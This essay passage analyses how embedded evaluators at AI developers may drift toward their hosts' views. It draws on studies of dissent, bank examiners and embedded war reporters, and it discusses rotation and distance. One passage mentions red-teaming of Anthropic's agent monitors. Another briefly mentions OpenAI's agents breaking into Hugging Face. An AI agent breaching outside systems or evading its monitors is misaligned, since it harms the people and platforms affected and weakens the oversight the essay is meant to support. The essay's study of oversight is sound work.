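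Role-played dissent can still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) gave groups a business decision and watched which articles they asked to read. Groups that agreed from the start mostly chose articles that supported their preference. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and real disagreement reduced it more. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with structured dissent made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups enjoyed themselves more and were more willing to keep working together.

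These experiments used temporary groups and low-stakes questions, so they don't show whether a dissenter can slow a change of belief over two years. They do suggest that a developer with one researcher who really puts the risk at 50% should ask her to speak before it asks a colleague to argue her view. Most of the burden falls on the real dissenter, since people may enjoy her company less, whereas nobody blames a colleague who was assigned the role. The debating experiments suggest that the assigned colleague may come to believe some of what they argue, which is a reason to rotate the role.

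### A profession outside the company

Dutch supervisors who identified strongly with their profession seemed less affected by their closeness to the financial industry. This is the main reason to hope that a professional body would help safety researchers. Such a body could give them a code to cite, colleagues whose respect doesn't depend on their employer, and confidential advice when they can't tell whether their standards have slipped.

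Much depends on what the profession expects of its members. In an experiment by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014), 128 employees of a large bank tossed coins in private and earned money for the results they reported. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs claimed to have won 58% of the tosses, while those asked about other things claimed 52%. Thinking of themselves as bankers apparently made some of them cheat. Later researchers found no clear effect at banks in other countries, so bankers may differ from place to place. Since 2015 the Netherlands has required all bank employees to take an oath, which a disciplinary body enforces. Such a body can punish someone for hiding a conflict of interest, but it could hardly punish a researcher who sincerely came to worry too little about the risks of AI.

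Outside evaluators of AI models have begun to agree on some norms of their own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that anyone working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes many of its proposals from independent auditing in other industries. A profession could grow out of this, but if most of its members expect to work for a developer at some point, it may spread the industry's outlook as easily as resist it.

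### Evaluators with a desk inside

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI developers, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators would have roughly an employee's access but work for someone else. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

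Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

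OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study a single large training run. Goodfire will look inside models to help OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks sounds a lot like contract work. He welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three fired researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat.

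The evaluators' employers are funded differently. METR relies on donations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies, though METR acknowledges that they have given it access and computing credits. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, and that no other company has deployed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as widely as Accenture has.

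Most of the safeguards concern money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The reported terms of METR's work at Anthropic don't limit how long its staff may stay, require rotation, or provide for checking whether the evaluators' views have changed. An evaluator could follow all the financial rules and still come to identify with the company.

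OpenAI's short visits limit familiarity, perhaps by accident. If an evaluator moved toward her hosts' view at one of the two weekly rates used earlier, and never moved back, she would close this much of the gap between them in log-odds:

| Length of stay | Who stays this long | At 2% a week | At 0.5% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Transluce at OpenAI | 11% | 3% |
| Four months | Apollo Research at OpenAI | 29% | 8% |
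| One year | | 65% | 23% |
| Five years | A lead audit partner in the US | over 99% | 73% |
| Seven years | A US nuclear inspector, at most | almost 100% | 84% |

Both rates are invented, but unless the true rate is much lower, the time limits that auditors and nuclear inspectors follow would take effect too late to prevent most of the drift. A limit of a few months would prevent more of it, but evaluators would have to leave soon after learning where to look.

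Another rule may unintentionally make drift more likely. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team is walled off, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. While this protects secrets, it also means the embedded evaluators can discuss their findings freely with Anthropic's staff but not with most of their METR colleagues, who would be best placed to notice a change in them.

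Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' resident bank examiners, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The examiner who said "I'm one of you" held that kind of post. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody pays her. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer.

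### Reporters who lived with soldiers

The closest evidence on how embedding affects an observer comes from journalists. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon let hundreds of reporters live and travel with military units. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2004) compared newspaper stories by embedded and non-embedded reporters from the first days of the war. The embedded reporters wrote more favorably about the military and individual troops, and they focused more on single events and gave less of the wider context. Pfau and other colleagues later found a similar pattern in television reports, and Haigh, Pfau and colleagues (2006) found it in newspaper coverage of both the invasion and the occupation.

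Friendship is one explanation for how embedded reporters covered the war, since they ate and slept beside the soldiers and relied on them for protection. But they also saw different things from other reporters. Andrew Lindner (2009) compared more than 700 articles by embedded reporters, reporters stationed in Baghdad and reporters who traveled independently. The embedded reporters relied heavily on soldiers as sources and wrote much less about what the war did to Iraqi civilians. They could have covered the war this way without growing any fonder of the soldiers, because they had few civilians to interview while traveling with a military unit.

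None of these studies measured what the reporters believed, and editors didn't assign them to units at random. An evaluator at an AI company is also in much less danger than a reporter in a war, so she should feel less dependent on her hosts. The closer parallel is that working inside the company can limit what she sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team may speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorizes, though it can suggest names. Its members could therefore get a one-sided picture even if friendly contact with staff didn't influence them.

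### What distance costs

Keeping evaluators outside the company would avoid these problems, but they would know much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on company procedures that outsiders can't see, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants inside access, but its argument about timing is still hard to dispute.

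Working closely with a developer doesn't always make people lenient. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The stay was short, and someone whose job is to break things has a strong incentive to find flaws.

The evidence favors having evaluators work closely with a developer when others can check their answers, such as what a model did last March or whether a monitor was switched on. Insiders see more, and even a friendly evaluator will find it hard to misreport such facts. The case for keeping evaluators at a distance is stronger when they have to give an overall verdict, such as whether a risk is "low" or "very low". Such a verdict consists largely of tone and context, and both changed in the embedded reporters' work.

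A developer could let an embedded team collect the facts and ask people who had never worked there to judge those facts. The outside judges would have no friends at the company, but they would see only what the team was allowed to pass on. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask for redactions that include the evidence behind a conclusion. If OpenAI did so, the outside judges would have to rely on the verdict of the embedded team, which had spent four months at the company.
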